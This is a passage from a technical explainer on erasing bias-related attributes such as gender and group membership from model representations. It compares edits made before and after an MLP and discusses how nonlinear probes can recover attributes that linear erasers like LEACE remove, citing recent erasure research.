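This result is stronger evidence of a useful repair than the WinoBias results, because the test measures a decision and differs from the data used to find the directions. It doesn't show where the bias arose, because the edit acts at every layer. It also doesn't show how the edit affects tasks that need the erased attribute, such as medical questions. A small change in an overall benchmark score could hide that effect. An edit can also shift errors from one class to another, as the ablations in CLIP did.

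When a bias comes from an interaction, the effect of an edit depends on what it erases and where. In the two-head model, the favoured and disfavoured groups have the same average activation before the MLP, so there is no difference to erase. After the MLP, group membership has its own coordinate, and erasing it in a single edit removes the bias. Average activations for gender, by contrast, differ before the MLP but not after it.

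| Attribute erased | Gap after erasing it before the MLP | Gap after erasing it after the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Group (older women and younger men, or everyone else) | 2 | 0 |
| Gender | 0 | 2 |

Editing every layer avoids having to choose the right one, but the researcher still has to choose an attribute that matters. Karvonen and Marks measured average differences by race and gender, which could miss a gender bias that changes direction with age. Erasing gender early enough would remove that bias too, provided later layers couldn't reconstruct gender from what remained.

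### Recovering an erased attribute

Methods such as LEACE make the groups' average activations exactly equal, which guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes can still recover the attribute. In the two-head model, for example, the residual stream contains $a$, $b$ and $ab$ after the MLP. A linear eraser for gender removes $a$, but a nonlinear probe can recover it by multiplying the other two, since $b \cdot ab = a$.

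A later MLP could do the same multiplication, so the guarantee protects a linear classifier at the end of the network better than it protects the layers in between. Even for linear probes, the guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. Only small differences remained in the hiring tests, which suggests that those models mostly didn't recover race or gender after the edit.

Stronger erasers also remove nonlinear traces, but they usually remove other information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that gender became steadily harder to recover from word vectors as its method kept fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measured this trade-off as erasure proceeded and found that its method preserved more useful information in representations from more capable models.

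Even perfect erasure of gender may leave a bias in place. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that a representation can be independent of one attribute and still reveal it to someone who knows a second. This is unavoidable if the two attributes are correlated and the representation keeps information about the second. It can also happen when they are unrelated, as in the two-head model. Suppose an eraser removes everything after the MLP except the score, $ab$. The score is independent of gender, so no probe can recover gender from it alone, but anyone who also knows an applicant's age can work it out. The gap of 2 also remains. An engineer checking a repair therefore has to measure the output again for combinations of attributes, even if every probe for gender fails.
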